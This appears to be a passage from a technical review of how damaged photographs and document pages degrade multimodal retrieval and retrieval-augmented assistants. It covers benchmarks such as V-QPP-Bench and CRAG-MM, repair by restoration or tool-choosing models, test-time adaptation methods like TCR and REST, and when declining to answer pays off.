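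More reasoning didn't reduce the accuracy lost on damaged images. Saxena and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-8B with a version that reasons at length before it answers. On MMBench, damage lowered the reasoning version's accuracy by 3.0 points on average and the ordinary version's by about 2.5. On MMMU-Pro, the losses were 3.8 and about 0.5 points. The reasoning version was still far more accurate on damaged MMMU-Pro images, at about 46% against 35%, because it scored much higher on clean images.

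Retrieval may also be at a disadvantage because a single embedding discards detail, while a model that writes text can usually draw on separate vectors for many parts of the image. BLIP isn't a clean test of this because its matching head also uses the image patches when it reorders the shortlist. Comparing Qwen3-VL with the embedding model built from it would be better. Both could receive the same damaged photographs and candidate captions, with Qwen3-VL choosing a caption and the embedding model ranking them. Repeating the test with four captions and then with a thousand would also show how much gallery size matters.

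Finally, a ranker always returns something, even for a completely black photograph, whereas a model that writes text can reply that the picture is too blurred to tell. None of these results measures that advantage, because *VLM-RobustBench* instructed models in its main runs to reply with only the letter of an option, and captioning scores give no credit for declining. A search service could withhold matches below a minimum similarity. But similarity can fall without changing the ranking, so a fixed threshold would also reject some searches that would have succeeded.

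## How retrieval failures reach an assistant's answers

A damaged photograph can cause errors at two steps in a retrieval-augmented assistant. The search may return the wrong item, and the language model, which usually receives the photograph too, may misread it.

The wrong item often looks plausible. In one failed search that Chen and colleagues report from SnapBench, heavy JPEG compression had removed the fine detail from a medicine box's label, and the search returned a different box from the same brand. In another, a slightly lower-resolution image of a smartphone returned the same model in a different colour. SnapBench covers only the search, so the effect on an assistant's answers has to be inferred. An assistant using the smartphone result would still answer a question about the battery correctly. But if asked how many tablets to take, an assistant using the medicine result might give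 the dose for a different medicine, and the user would have no reason to doubt it.

*Fix Before Search* traces examples from the corrupted image to the model's answer. In one, the question is who designed the Casa de les Punxes, a building in Barcelona. With the original photograph, the search finds a passage that names the architect, Josep Puig i Cadafalch. With an overexposed copy, it finds a passage on Art Nouveau that mentions Lluís Domènech i Montaner, and the model gives his name instead. A retrieval failure doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. When a photograph of a Swiss lake is upside down, the search returns a passage about an American hydroelectric project, and the model declines to answer.

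### Splitting accuracy into its parts

A simple formula connects the search to the answers:

accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)·b

Here r is the share of questions for which the search finds the necessary evidence, a is the accuracy on those questions, and b is the accuracy on the rest. In the invented example below, damage first lowers only r, then both r and a.

| | r | a | b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
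| Clean photographs | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 65% |
| The search gets worse | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 55% |
| The search and the reading get worse | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 46% |

When only the search gets worse, each lost point of recall lowers accuracy by a − b points, which is half a point here. A small drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the search is robust. The model may answer many questions correctly without the evidence, or it may make poor use of the evidence it retrieves.

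The split of the 19-point loss between search and reading depends on which drop is counted first. In the order shown, search accounts for 10 points and reading for 9. If the drop in a is counted first, reading accounts for 12 and search for 7. The 3-point difference comes from questions that either failure alone would have caused the assistant to get wrong.

In practice, a and b also depend on which questions are in each group. Evidence that is easy to find may also be easy to read, and damage moves questions from one group to the other. If the damaged photograph is the query, b can drop too, because the model has only a poor image to work from when the search fails.

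### When a failed search is worse than no search

It is tempting to assume that b equals the model's accuracy without any search, c. But a failed search still returns something, and the wrong passage can talk a model out of an answer that it would have got right. Searching pays off only if r·a + (1 − r)·b is greater than c, which means

r > (c − b) / (a − b)

If c is 0.40 in the example above, the search must succeed for at least 30% of questions on clean photographs. If a drops to 0.60 while b and c stay the same, it must succeed for at least 43%. Damage to the photographs can therefore lower recall and also raise the recall the assistant needs.

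*SUPERGLASSES* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found real systems below this threshold. The researchers collected 2,422 photographs with three brands of smart glasses and wrote a question for each. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 32.8% correctly without searching, but 19.5% when it always received the results of an image search. Llama-3.2-11B fell from 23.5% to 17.1%. Since accuracy with the search is an average of a and b, at least one of them must be lower than the model's accuracy on the same questions without a search. It is probably b, because correct evidence should rarely hurt accuracy.

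Qwen's accuracy fell from 25.7% to 11.8% even on questions that annotators had marked as needing an image search. These photographs often contained a lot of irrelevant background, though they were not deliberately damaged, and the basic image search used the whole picture. Similarly, in *CrossModalQA* (2026), a test with questions that span several articles and images, every multimodal retrieval system scored below GPT-4o without retrieval.

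Searching only when necessary can improve an assistant's answers. Jiang and colleagues built an assistant that first decides whether it can answer directly. It scored 44.1%, compared with 32.0% for a version that had the same search tools but always searched. *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (2026) describes a classifier that uses the model's internal activity to decide whether to use the results of a reverse image search. On three datasets, this was more accurate than always using the results. Neither test shows whether such decisions stay reliable when the photograph is damaged.

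### Query photographs damaged in ten ways

*Fix Before Search*, from February 2026, introduced V-QPP-Bench, a benchmark that mainly tests whether models can repair a photograph before the search but also measures what happens without repair. It has 46,700 queries, made by damaging each of 4,670 photographs in ten ways. The photographs are paired with questions that require facts from Wikipedia, such as "What country does this lake belong to?"

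In the main tests, the search uses only the photograph. It has to find a 100-word passage containing the answer among roughly 900 to 1,200 passages chosen for that query. A language model then receives the five top-ranked passages, the photograph and the question. The table shows how much recall at 5 fell.

| Damage | Setting | Drop in R@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | a place name in the bottom right corner | very small |
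| Brightness | 25% to 175% of the original | 4.7% |
| Blur | Gaussian kernel 9 to 27 pixels wide | 5.2% |
| Noise | Gaussian, spread of 0.05 to 0.2 | 12.3% |
| Cropping | 40% to 70% of the width and height kept | 19.1% |
| Overlay | an unrelated object covers part of the picture | 23.1% |
| Flip | horizontal, vertical or both | 33.5% |
| Rotation | 90, 180 or 270 degrees | 49% |
| Grid | the picture is one of four in a square | 80.6% |
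| Scene | the picture appears on a screen in a cluttered scene | 98.6% |

The small losses at the top are partly due to mild settings. For example, the noise has a maximum spread of 0.2, compared with 0.38 in the caption benchmark by Qiu and colleagues. The drop for flipping probably comes mostly from upside-down photographs rather than mirror images, since two thirds of the flipped photographs are upside down if the three flip settings are equally common.

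The two largest drops, for the grid and the scene, aren't comparable with the results for blur or noise. For these two, the researchers added a location to the question, such as "According to left screen". But the search in the main tests never receives the question, so it has no way to identify which of several pictures the user means. Recall would fall sharply even with an encoder that recognised every object perfectly. This is a good argument for cropping to the right object before the search.

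#### From recall to answers

The researchers gave the retrieved passages to a range of models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and several versions of Qwen3-VL, all released in 2024 or 2025. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer word for word. The losses in accuracy largely followed those in recall. They were severe for scenes, grids, rotation and flipping, and fairly small for noise, blur and brightness.

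Watermarks were the exception. They hardly affected recall, but some models gave considerably worse answers, so in the formula r barely changed while a fell. In one example, the search correctly returned a passage placing Lake Sils in Switzerland, but the photograph carried the watermark "San Francisco, California" and the model answered "United States". A test of the search alone would have missed this failure. The results exaggerate the usual effect of a watermark, because many of the questions ask where something is and this watermark names a place. A photographer's name would probably mislead fewer models.

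A smaller test replaced the benchmark's search with Google Lens and used the titles of the top five web pages as evidence. Accuracy was 56% with the original photographs, 52% with blur, 44% with rotation or noise, and 12% with a watermark or a scene. The test had 25 questions, so each counts for four percentage points and most of these differences mean little. The drop for watermarks, from 14 correct answers to 3, is too large to dismiss. Lens may have searched for the place name in the watermark, or the language model may have treated that name as correct. The test recorded only the final answers, so the cause is unclear.

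### Damaged document pages

Chen and colleagues measured both page search and answer accuracy on Distortion-VisRAG, where the damage is in the gallery. In the full test, VisRAG searched the pages and passed the top result to MiniCPM-V 2.6, a multimodal model from 2024. In their "oracle" setting, the same model received the correct page without a search. The table gives answer accuracy in percent.

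| Pages | After a search | With the correct page | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50.4 | 63.4 | 13.0 |
| Synthetic damage | 42.0 | 51.5 | 9.6 |
| Photographed | 43.0 | 62.7 | 19.7 |

Synthetic damage lowers scores by 8.4 points when the model answers from search results and by 11.8 points when it is given the correct page. VisRAG's search also got worse, even though the model's difficulty reading damaged pages seems at first to explain the whole loss.

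The likely reason is that the same pages fail at both stages. Suppose 20 pages out of 100 become illegible, and the model previously answered 12 of the questions about them correctly. When the model is given the correct pages, its score drops by 12 points. If the search also misses those 20 pages, the score on the full test drops by 12 too, because the model could not have read them anyway. Both tests count the same 12 questions, and neither shows how much harm the search would do by itself.

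Another result from Chen and colleagues supports this explanation. When they ran the same answering model with the search component of their own system, RobustVisRAG, the search score on synthetic damage rose by 7.3 points, but accuracy rose only from 42.0% to 42.2%. If many of the newly found pages were badly damaged, the model may have been unable to read them.

The results differ for photographed pages. Accuracy is 62.7% when the model is given the correct page, so it can read most of them well enough, but accuracy is nearly 20 points lower when it relies on search. Retrieval is the main obstacle here. However, the photographed set contains different pages from the clean set, so these figures can't show how many of the retrieval errors come from photographing the pages, or whether photographing a page makes it harder to read.

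Passing more pages to the model recovers only a little of the loss. With RobustVisRAG's search on the photographed pages, accuracy rose from 44.7% with one page to 47.1% with three, still far below 62.7%.

Weak OCR harms the answer even when the search has found the correct page. When GPT-4o received that page as an image, its accuracy fell from 63.5% on clean pages to 54.5% under synthetic damage, a relative loss of 14%. When it received OCR text of the same pages, accuracy fell from 53.1% to 37.9%, a relative loss of 29%. A stronger OCR model than the lightweight program used here might narrow the gap, as it did for page search.

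To separate the effect of image damage on retrieval from its effect on reading, researchers could search the damaged pages but give the model a clean copy of the top-ranked page, then search the clean pages but give it a damaged copy. Comparing these runs with fully clean and fully damaged ones would show the loss from retrieval, the loss from reading and the overlap between them. The synthetic part of Distortion-VisRAG already has clean and damaged copies of every page.

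### Photographs from smart glasses

The fullest test of assistants with real photographs is Meta's *CRAG-MM* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It contains 7,943 images, of which 6,248 are first-person pictures that mimic what smart glasses capture. The questions include whether a dryer will work in Europe and what a sofa costs on Amazon. For the search, *CRAG-MM* provides a collection of web pages and an index of 68,000 images linked to facts about 26,000 objects and places.

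The index covers 93.4% of the objects that the questions are about, but a search with the whole photograph finds the right one only 51.9% of the time. Cropping the photographs by hand raised recall to 58.0%. Of the 48 points by which whole-photograph search falls short of perfect recall, gaps in the index account for about 7 and cropping recovers about 6. The other 35 are cases where the object is in the index but the search misses it even with a cropped photograph.

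Image defects can't explain most of the search failures. Wang and colleagues labelled 15% of the images as dark, blurred, truncated, occluded or rotated. Even if the search failed for all of these, it must also have failed for about 39% of the others, because overall recall was 51.9%. Everyday snapshots also differ from tidy reference pictures, which causes problems even when the image has no defects. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2025) won a prize for first-person images in a competition based on CRAG-MM. Their paper, *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25*, gives the example of a car parked in front of a building, where CLIP's embedding of the whole photograph resembles that of a building more than that of the car. They found that directly adding the top one, three or five image results made their system's answers worse.

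#### What the object's name is worth

*CRAG-MM-Diagnostics* (BehnamGhader et al., 2026) used 1,149 of these questions to examine each stage separately. It excluded photographs too blurred to locate the object, so its results show how an assistant fails on mostly usable pictures. In some runs, it replaced the photograph with the object's correct name, as in "Is the Lexus GX 470 sold in South America?" The table gives accuracy in percent.

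| What the model receives | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no search | 48.9 | 26.2 |
| Photograph and image search | 61.5 | 27.2 |
| Photograph and text search | 56.7 | 31.0 |
| Photograph and both searches | 61.5 | 34.4 |
| The same, with automatic cropping | 62.2 | 34.7 |
| Correct name, no search | 59.6 | 34.7 |
| Correct name and text search | 73.3 | 57.2 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that finding and using knowledge is the main bottleneck, because giving GPT-5 the correct name removes only 20.9% of its errors when it can't search. In those runs, the model also has to remember the fact. With text search, the correct name removes 38% of the errors for both models. A name helps more when the assistant can search, because it turns "Is this sold in South America?" into a query that a search engine can use. Most of GPT-5's errors remain either way, so the conclusion still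 holds, but the 20.9% figure understates how much recognising the object matters.

Image damage that hides an object's identity can both prevent the model from recognizing the object and remove the most useful word from its text search.

#### Answers by type of defect

Wang and colleagues also tested the commercial assistants GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 between 1 and 10 September 2025. Newer models have since replaced all three. The assistants used their own web search instead of the benchmark's index, so the 51.9% recall doesn't apply to them.

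"Truthfulness" is the benchmark's average score, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. No system scored above 20% on dark photographs or 24% on occluded ones, while GPT-5 averaged 32% over all single questions. Wang and colleagues report that low image quality reduced truthfulness by up to 46%. They probably mean percentage points, since they also describe a rise from −8.6 to 19.7 as "+28%".

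These comparisons are not paired, because the dark photographs show different objects and come with different questions from the normal ones. Some of the difference may have nothing to do with light. The groups are also small. The benchmark has 124 occluded images, and Wang and colleagues tested the commercial assistants on the public test set, which contains about 30% of the data, so the score for occluded images may rest on fewer than 40 photographs.

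For simpler systems that used the benchmark's index, adding image search changed truthfulness by −11% to +10%, depending on the defect in the photograph. These results don't show which defects make image search worth using.

### Declining to answer

An assistant that suspects its search has failed can say that it doesn't know. Whether it should depends on the cost of a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses w points, answering with a probability p of being right earns p − w(1 − p) on average. This is positive when

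p > w / (1 + w)

In CRAG-MM, a wrong answer is as bad as a correct one is good (w = 1), so the assistant should answer when it is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong answer about a medicine is nine times as bad as a correct one is good, the assistant should answer only when it is at least 90% sure.

Damage makes this decision more important. In the example from the start of this section, an assistant that always answers gets 65% right and 35% wrong on clean photographs, for a truthfulness of 30%. When damage lowers both r and a, it gets 46% right and 54% wrong, for a truthfulness of −8%. If it could recognise every failed search and decline, its truthfulness would be 40% on clean photographs and 12% on damaged ones, though it would give fewer correct answers.

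The CRAG-MM results show how differently real systems make this trade. All values are percentages for single questions.

| System | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, own search | 62.7 | 6.8 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, own search | 58.2 | 3.1 | 38.7 | 19.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, own search | 45.7 | 5.8 | 48.5 | −2.8 |
| GPT-5 mini, benchmark's search | 48.7 | 34.1 | 17.2 | 31.5 |
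| Competition winner | 29.3 | 61.2 | 9.6 | 19.7 |

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini score almost the same on truthfulness, although GPT-5's rate of correct answers is 14 points higher and its rate of wrong answers is 13 points higher. A user might prefer GPT-5 if they can easily check its answers, and GPT-5 mini otherwise. The competition winner, which Wang and colleagues tested on a separate private set, has the lowest rates of both correct and wrong answers.

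The winning systems' truthfulness was fairly stable across types of image defect, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that robustness can improve. This stability could also come from systems often declining to answer, because a declined question scores zero whether the photograph is sharp or dark. A system that declines most questions will show small differences between image groups even if its search is no more robust.

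#### How a system decides to decline

*Multi-Stage Verification-Centric Framework for Mitigating Hallucination in Multi-Modal RAG* (Chen, Wongso and colleagues, 2025) describes an especially cautious competition entry. The system answers each question once with the retrieved text and once without it, and the model rates its confidence in the answer. If the two answers disagree or the confidence is below 0.9, the system responds "I don't know".

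In their own test, the system with plain retrieval answered 27.9% of questions correctly and 62.5% incorrectly. With the checks, it answered 14.4% correctly and 2.9% incorrectly, and declined to answer the other 82.7%. Truthfulness, the correct share minus the incorrect share, rose from −34.6% to 11.5%. The percentages would fit a test of 104 questions, which would mean the system with the checks got 15 right and 3 wrong.

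The agreement rule can discard a correct answer that only the search could have supplied. Retrieval is most valuable when the model doesn't know the answer, and in those cases the answers with and without the retrieved text will often differ. The rule does protect against the error with the Barcelona architect, as long as the model would have given a different name without the misleading passage.

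Xia and colleagues instead trained their model to decline some questions. If their system got a question wrong, they labelled it unanswerable and used "I don't know" as the target answer. They also tried reinforcement learning with a reward of k for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong one. A larger k makes the model answer more often, because answering has a higher expected reward than declining whenever the probability of being correct is above 1/(k + 1). But the labels depend on what the system could answer during training. If damaged images later make its searches fail more often, the model may keep answering questions for which it no longer has the evidence.

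To test this, one could ask a model the same questions with clean and damaged photographs, then count how many correct answers become "I don't know" and how many become wrong answers. V-QPP-Bench has the necessary pairs of photographs, but it gives both outcomes a score of zero, so the model that declined to name the lake's country scores the same as the one that named the wrong architect.

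## Repairing the photograph before the search

A system can try to repair a damaged photograph before it computes the embedding. It can run every image through a restoration model, a neural network trained to turn damaged pictures into clean ones. Or it can let a multimodal language model identify the fault and choose a tool, such as rotation or cropping. So far, turning pictures the right way up and cutting away clutter have helped searches far more than removing blur or noise.

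### Restoring every image

Chen and colleagues tested the first approach on Distortion-VisRAG. They ran the pages through PromptIR, a general-purpose restoration model, and then used VisRAG unchanged. Search scores are MRR@10 multiplied by 100, and answer scores are percentages.

| Pages | Search, as they were | Search, restored | Answers, as they were | Answers, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 77.6 | 77.8 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
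| Synthetic damage | 66.0 | 66.5 | 42.0 | 42.3 |
| Photographed | 56.5 | 53.6 | 43.0 | 40.4 |

Restoration recovered only about half a point of the 11.6 points lost to synthetic damage, and it made photographed pages harder to find. The training data may explain the harm to photographed pages. Restoration models are usually trained on clean pictures damaged by software, which may include nothing like a crumpled page or the shadow of a hand. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that restoration may distort clean images, but this seems less likely because scores on clean pages rose slightly. The published averages combine all five kinds of photographed damage, so they can't show which kinds restoration made worse.

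### Why a better-looking picture can be harder to match

A restoration model receives only the damaged picture, so it has no extra evidence about the original scene. It fills in detail using general patterns in how pictures look. Suppose a photograph shows a number 12 bus, but blur leaves a 60% probability that the first digit is a 1 and a 40% probability that it is a 7. A model trained to keep pixel errors small will draw a faint mixture of the two. A generative model will draw one sharp digit, which looks much better but may be wrong. If it draws a 7, the image's embedding moves towards captions about the number 72 bus.

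In the notation used earlier, damage moves the query by d and restoration moves it again by r, so the margin becomes

m + (d + r)·(t − t')

Restoration helps against the wrong caption t' only if r·(t − t') is positive, and a sharper picture doesn't guarantee that.

In *Restore What Matters*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that restoring images can make face recognition slightly worse. They used long-distance video in which moving air blurs and warps the faces. The right person was among the first 20 results in 87.2% of searches without restoration and 86.5% with it. In one example, the restored face was clearly sharper but less similar to its correct match. The researchers blame assumptions that restoration models learn, such as that faces are symmetrical, which can make an unusual face look more typical.

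*FDIR* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared seven restoration methods, including its own, on JPEG-compressed photographs. One test was an image-to-image search with 300 ImageNet photographs as queries and a gallery of 20,000 images. The table gives the share of searches whose first result was correct, averaged over six image encoders, including CLIP.

| Restoration | JPEG quality 20 | JPEG quality 30 |
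|---|---|---|
| None | 68.4% | 70.2% |
| Four methods that minimise pixel error | 68.0% to 69.0% | 69.2% to 69.8% |
| DiffBIR (generative) | 61.8% | 61.7% |
| CODiff (generative) | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| FDIR (generative guide, then a pixel correction) | 69.1% | 70.7% |

At JPEG quality 30, five of the seven restoration methods made the search worse. DiffBIR and CODiff both build on image generators, but one lost more than six points and the other gained more than two. At quality 5, which is much harsher, DiffBIR's pictures scored closer to the originals than the unrestored JPEGs did on a measure of perceived similarity, although their pixel errors were larger. The researchers did not measure search at that quality, so the two results only suggest a link.

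At quality 20, FDIR produced 12 more correct results in 1,800 searches. The gain was larger at quality 10, from 64.1% to 67.3%, presumably because there was more damage to undo. The benefit also depends on the task. At quality 20, the same method raised an object detection score by 7.3 points.

Restoring a gallery takes time but only has to be done once. FDIR takes about 50 milliseconds to restore a 256-by-256-pixel image, so a million images would take 14 hours on one graphics card, compared with 27 days for DiffBIR.

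### Restoration trained for matching

Guo and colleagues also trained the restoration and recognition models together, passing the recognition error back through the restoration model so that it learned to make changes that help with matching. They added a classifier that skips restoration for about 70% of the videos that are already clean. With both additions, the right person was among the first 20 results in 87.4% of searches, compared with 87.2% without restoration. In the introduction, they claim gains of over 3% on every measure, but the three measures in the results table improved by 0.2 to 1.5 points.

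Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust-U1*, trained a multimodal model to restore its own input. One reward was for structural similarity to the clean picture. The other was for a similar CLIP embedding:

reward = exp(−α(1 − similarity))

Here α sets how quickly the reward falls as the two embeddings move apart. This reward is close to what a search needs, but the tests covered question answering, not retrieval. The first training stage also used ImageNet-C, so that suite can't fairly test this model.

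Training a restoration model on the right kind of damage also has limits. In *Feature Recovery for Object Understanding After Irreversible Fire Damage*, Tiwari, Stoica and colleagues (2026) used pictures of burnt objects, mostly computer-generated, to search for pictures of the same objects undamaged. With InternVL3.5, a multimodal model, R@1 was 93.9% for light damage and 28.1% for the most severe. A restoration model trained on pairs of burnt and intact objects brought only modest gains, and correcting the multimodal model's internal features worked better. Fire changes the object itself, and a charred lump may be consistent with many different originals.

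### Letting a model choose the tool

*Fix Before Search* tests the second approach on V-QPP-Bench, its collection of photographs damaged in ten ways. The model can use eight tools:

- **Rotate** by 90, 180 or 270 degrees
- **Flip** horizontally, vertically or both
- **Brighten or darken** by a chosen factor
- **Deblur**, with no settings
- **Denoise**, with no settings
- **Locate** an object from a description and return a box around it
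- **Crop** to a box
- **Fill** a box with white

One query in the benchmark shows four pictures arranged in a square, with Thun Castle at the upper left. The question is which country the building in the upper left belongs to.

1. Without a repair, the search returns a passage about Reinhardsbrunn, a landmark in Germany, and the assistant answers "Germany".
2. For the repair, a model receives the image, the question and a description of the tools. It replies with a list of operations, in this case a crop with the corners of the upper left picture.
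3. A program carries out the crop and computes a new embedding.
4. The new search finds a passage that places Thun Castle in the Swiss canton of Bern.
5. The answering model receives the cropped picture, the question and the retrieved passages, and answers "Switzerland".

In the main tests, the search doesn't receive the question, so the crop also adds information about which picture the user means. This accounts for some of the gain on grids and cluttered scenes.

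#### Scoring the repair

The researchers scored the choice of tools and the settings separately. A choice counts as correct only if the model selects every tool type the repair needs. For rotations and flips, the setting is either right or wrong. For crops and fills, the score is the area shared by the chosen box and the correct box, divided by the area they cover together. If the model keeps the whole left half instead of the upper left quarter, it scores 0.5, even though the crop still contains two pictures. Choosing the wrong tool scores zero.

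The brightness score is lenient:

score = exp(−0.5 × |chosen factor − correct factor|)

A factor of 1 leaves the image unchanged, but a model that always chose this tool with that factor would still average 0.62 if the benchmark's four brightness levels are equally common.

#### Ideal tools, untrained models and a trained one

To measure how much repair could help at best, the researchers applied the correct tool with the correct settings. This recovered most of the lost performance for rotation, flips and cluttered scenes, but little for noise, blur, brightness or cropping.

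Models without special training fell far short of that ceiling. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL improved results mainly on rotated and flipped pictures. Most models relied on a few tools regardless of what was wrong with the picture, and some made results worse. Newer models may do better.

The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B to produce the ideal list of operations for 1,000 damaged queries, made by damaging 100 photographs in ten ways each. The fine-tuned model only repaired the photographs, while the original version wrote the answers. The fine-tuned model chose tools about as well as GPT-4o or better, and it chose the best settings of any model except for rotation and flips, where GPT-4o did better. Recall and answer accuracy improved for nearly every fault, most of all for scenes, grids and rotation.

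The published numbers are clearest for the small Google Lens test, which used 25 questions. This table counts correct answers and groups similar faults.

| Damage | Original photo | No repair | Ideal tool | Untrained model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, flip (of 50) | 28 | 21 | 27 | 16 | 24 |
| Grid, scene (of 50) | 28 | 7 | 27 | 6 | 20 |
| Overlay, watermark (of 50) | 28 | 14 | 26 | 11 | 25 |
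| Brightness, blur, noise (of 75) | 42 | 36 | 32 | 30 | 35 |
| Cropping (of 25) | 14 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| All (of 250) | 140 | 88 | 122 | 72 | 114 |

The untrained model did worse than no repair in every group. Even the "ideal" tools led to four fewer correct answers on brightness, blur and noise. Every row reuses the same 25 questions, so differences of a few answers mean little, but the gains on grids, scenes and watermarks are too large to attribute to chance.

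#### Three embedding models

The researchers ran the main tests with an embedding model called Nomic, then repeated the search with GME and CLIP. With all three, ideal tools restored recall after rotation and clutter but did little for blur, noise and cropping, and the fine-tuned model beat the untrained one.

This agreement is almost guaranteed for exact repairs. Rotating an upside-down photograph by 180 degrees restores the original pixels, so any encoder produces the original embedding. The check is more informative for imperfect repairs such as deblurring, where the encoders could have produced different results. The agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on one search model, but every test used the same faults and repair tools.

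### What a repair can bring back

| Damage | Ideal repair in V-QPP-Bench | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, flip | turn or mirror it back | nothing |
| Grid | crop to the right picture | nothing |
| Scene | locate the screen and crop to it | detail lost when the picture shrank to fit the screen |
| Overlay, watermark | fill with white | whatever was underneath |
| Brightness | reverse the factor | parts that had turned pure white, and some fine shades |
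| Blur, noise | deblur or denoise | some fine detail |
| Cropping | none | 51% to 84% of the picture's area |

Damage can be reversible in one part of a photograph and permanent in another. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, brightening by a factor of 1.75 turns every pixel value of 146 or more into 255. Those pixels stay identical when the picture is darkened again, so a pale façade loses its texture, while the darker street below it is restored almost completely. A repair can also help without recovering lost detail. For example, painting over the "San Francisco" watermark doesn't reveal the lake behind it, but it stops the assistant from placing a Swiss lake in the United States.

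Blur is harder to classify because the benchmark's repair tool is weak. The tool uses Richardson–Lucy deconvolution, which estimates the sharp picture, blurs the estimate and corrects it wherever the result differs from the photograph. This method requires knowing the width of the blur, but the tool is always set to 15 pixels. The benchmark uses widths of 9, 15, 21 and 27, so the "ideal" repair uses the right width for only one of the four blur levels. Its poor results therefore don't prove that the detail was lost. A better tool might recover more from light blur, although the PromptIR results show that this can't be assumed.

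Detail missing from a damaged image is sometimes available from another source. *Beyond Readability* (2026) compares reading the damaged text directly with identifying the item and looking up its text in a catalogue. Reading was more accurate overall, but the lookup did better at the strongest levels of damage.

### Faults outside the training set

The fine-tuned model was trained and tested on the same ten types of fault. The test photographs were new, but their faults came from the same small set of settings. The watermark always had the same words in the same corner, and the cluttered scenes used only four templates, each with the screen in a fixed place. The model could have memorized those positions, so its scores don't show whether it could find a poster in an unfamiliar shop window or remove a logo from the middle of a picture.

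Other common cases are missing. The rotate tool can't straighten a photograph tilted by ten degrees. Each query has only one fault, while a real photograph may be dark, blurred and crooked at once. The 1,000 training examples also include no undamaged photographs, so the model learns to leave a picture alone only from the cropped ones, a tenth of the total.

Unnecessary repairs matter because many photographs in a real service have nothing wrong with them. If a share p of the photographs is damaged, repair raises accuracy on those by g points and lowers it on the rest by h points, it pays off only when

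p·g > (1 − p)·h

With 20% damaged, a gain of 10 points on those and a loss of 3 on the rest, overall accuracy falls by 0.4 points.

*DocIntent* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) guards against harmful repairs to photographed documents. A multimodal model first decides whether it can answer the question from the page as it is. If not, it picks the most obstructive fault and applies a tool to fix it. It then compares the pages before and after, and if the relevant text has become harder to read, it undoes the repair and stops using that tool. On WildDoc, a test with real photographs, this raised the average score of Qwen3.5-9B from 68.5 to 71.6 and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 83.0 to 84.3, without any training.

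WildDoc tests question answering on a page the model already has, so it doesn't show whether the same check would improve a search. A search service could instead search with both the original and the repaired photograph and let a reranker choose among the combined results. A bad repair would then add wrong candidates without removing the right one, but the service would have to run a second search.

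## Making the encoder and the ranking more robust

A developer can change the model that embeds a damaged photograph, or the way the search combines its scores, instead of repairing the photograph. TCR and its successor REST adjust the model while it is in use, whereas RobustVisRAG trains the model on damaged pages beforehand. MOOR changes how much the image and text scores count, without changing the model.

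### Adapting to queries as they arrive

Test-time adaptation updates a model on the unlabelled inputs it receives during use. Li, Hu and colleagues designed TCR to do this for retrieval. It updates only the normalisation layers of the query encoder, which hold a small share of the parameters. It leaves the gallery encoder unchanged, so the stored embeddings remain valid.

For image-to-text search, TCR works as follows:

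1. The model embeds a batch of 64 query photographs.
2. It finds the most similar caption in the gallery for each photograph. These 64 captions form a small temporary gallery.
3. It converts each photograph's similarities to these captions into probabilities.
4. It calculates a loss from the probabilities and the embeddings, then updates the normalisation layers to reduce it.

With s(i, j) for the similarity of photograph i and caption j, the probability is

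p(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)/0.02) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/0.02)

The small gallery keeps these probabilities usable. If one caption scores 0.1 higher than each of the others, it gets a probability of 70% among 64 captions but only 0.6% among COCO's 25,000, where the prediction would seem highly uncertain.

#### The three losses

The main loss rewards confidence. With Eᵢ for the entropy of photograph i's probabilities, it is the average of wᵢEᵢ over the photographs with a weight above zero, where

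wᵢ = max(1 − Eᵢ/E_max, 0)

Lowering the entropy makes the model more certain of its current first choice, which is harmful if that choice is wrong. The weight therefore excludes photographs with an entropy above E_max and gives the most confident matches the most influence.

TCR sets E_max from the pairs that most resemble the original training data. For a photograph z, its closest caption g and the batch averages z̄_Q and z̄_G, it calculates

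2‖z − g‖ − ‖z − z̄_Q‖ − ‖g − z̄_G‖

and selects the 30% of pairs with the lowest values. In these pairs, the photograph and caption are close together but far from their respective averages. A confident wrong match can meet this test too.

The other two losses act on crowding and the modality gap:

spread loss = average of exp(−‖zᵢ − z̄_Q‖/10)

gap loss = (current gap − gap among the selected pairs)²

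In an ablation with BLIP on undamaged COCO photographs, the confidence loss alone raised image-to-text R@1 from 59.3% to 67.4%. The spread loss alone raised it to 64.9%, the gap loss alone to 64.3%, and all three together to 68.9%. The separate gains add up to 18.7 points, but the combined gain is only 9.6, so the losses must partly fix the same errors.

#### What REST changes

REST gives each photograph more captions to choose from. Li, Yang and Peng add the ten closest captions for every other photograph in the batch and ten cluster centres of the whole gallery, which makes up to 641 candidates. They also add a loss that directly compares the top caption with a close competitor:

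log(score of the competitor) − log(score of the top caption)

They justify this loss with a theorem. When a model minimises entropy, the gradient is larger for an unlikely caption than for a close competitor, so training would neglect the competitor. The theorem is correct for gradients with respect to probabilities, but training changes the similarities from which the probabilities are computed. The gradient with respect to a similarity is −p(log p + E)/0.02, where p is the caption's probability and E is the entropy. If the top caption has a probability of 0.7, its competitor 0.2, and 100 others 0.001 each, this gradient is about twelve times as large for the competitor as for any of the unlikely captions, which reverses the theorem's ordering.

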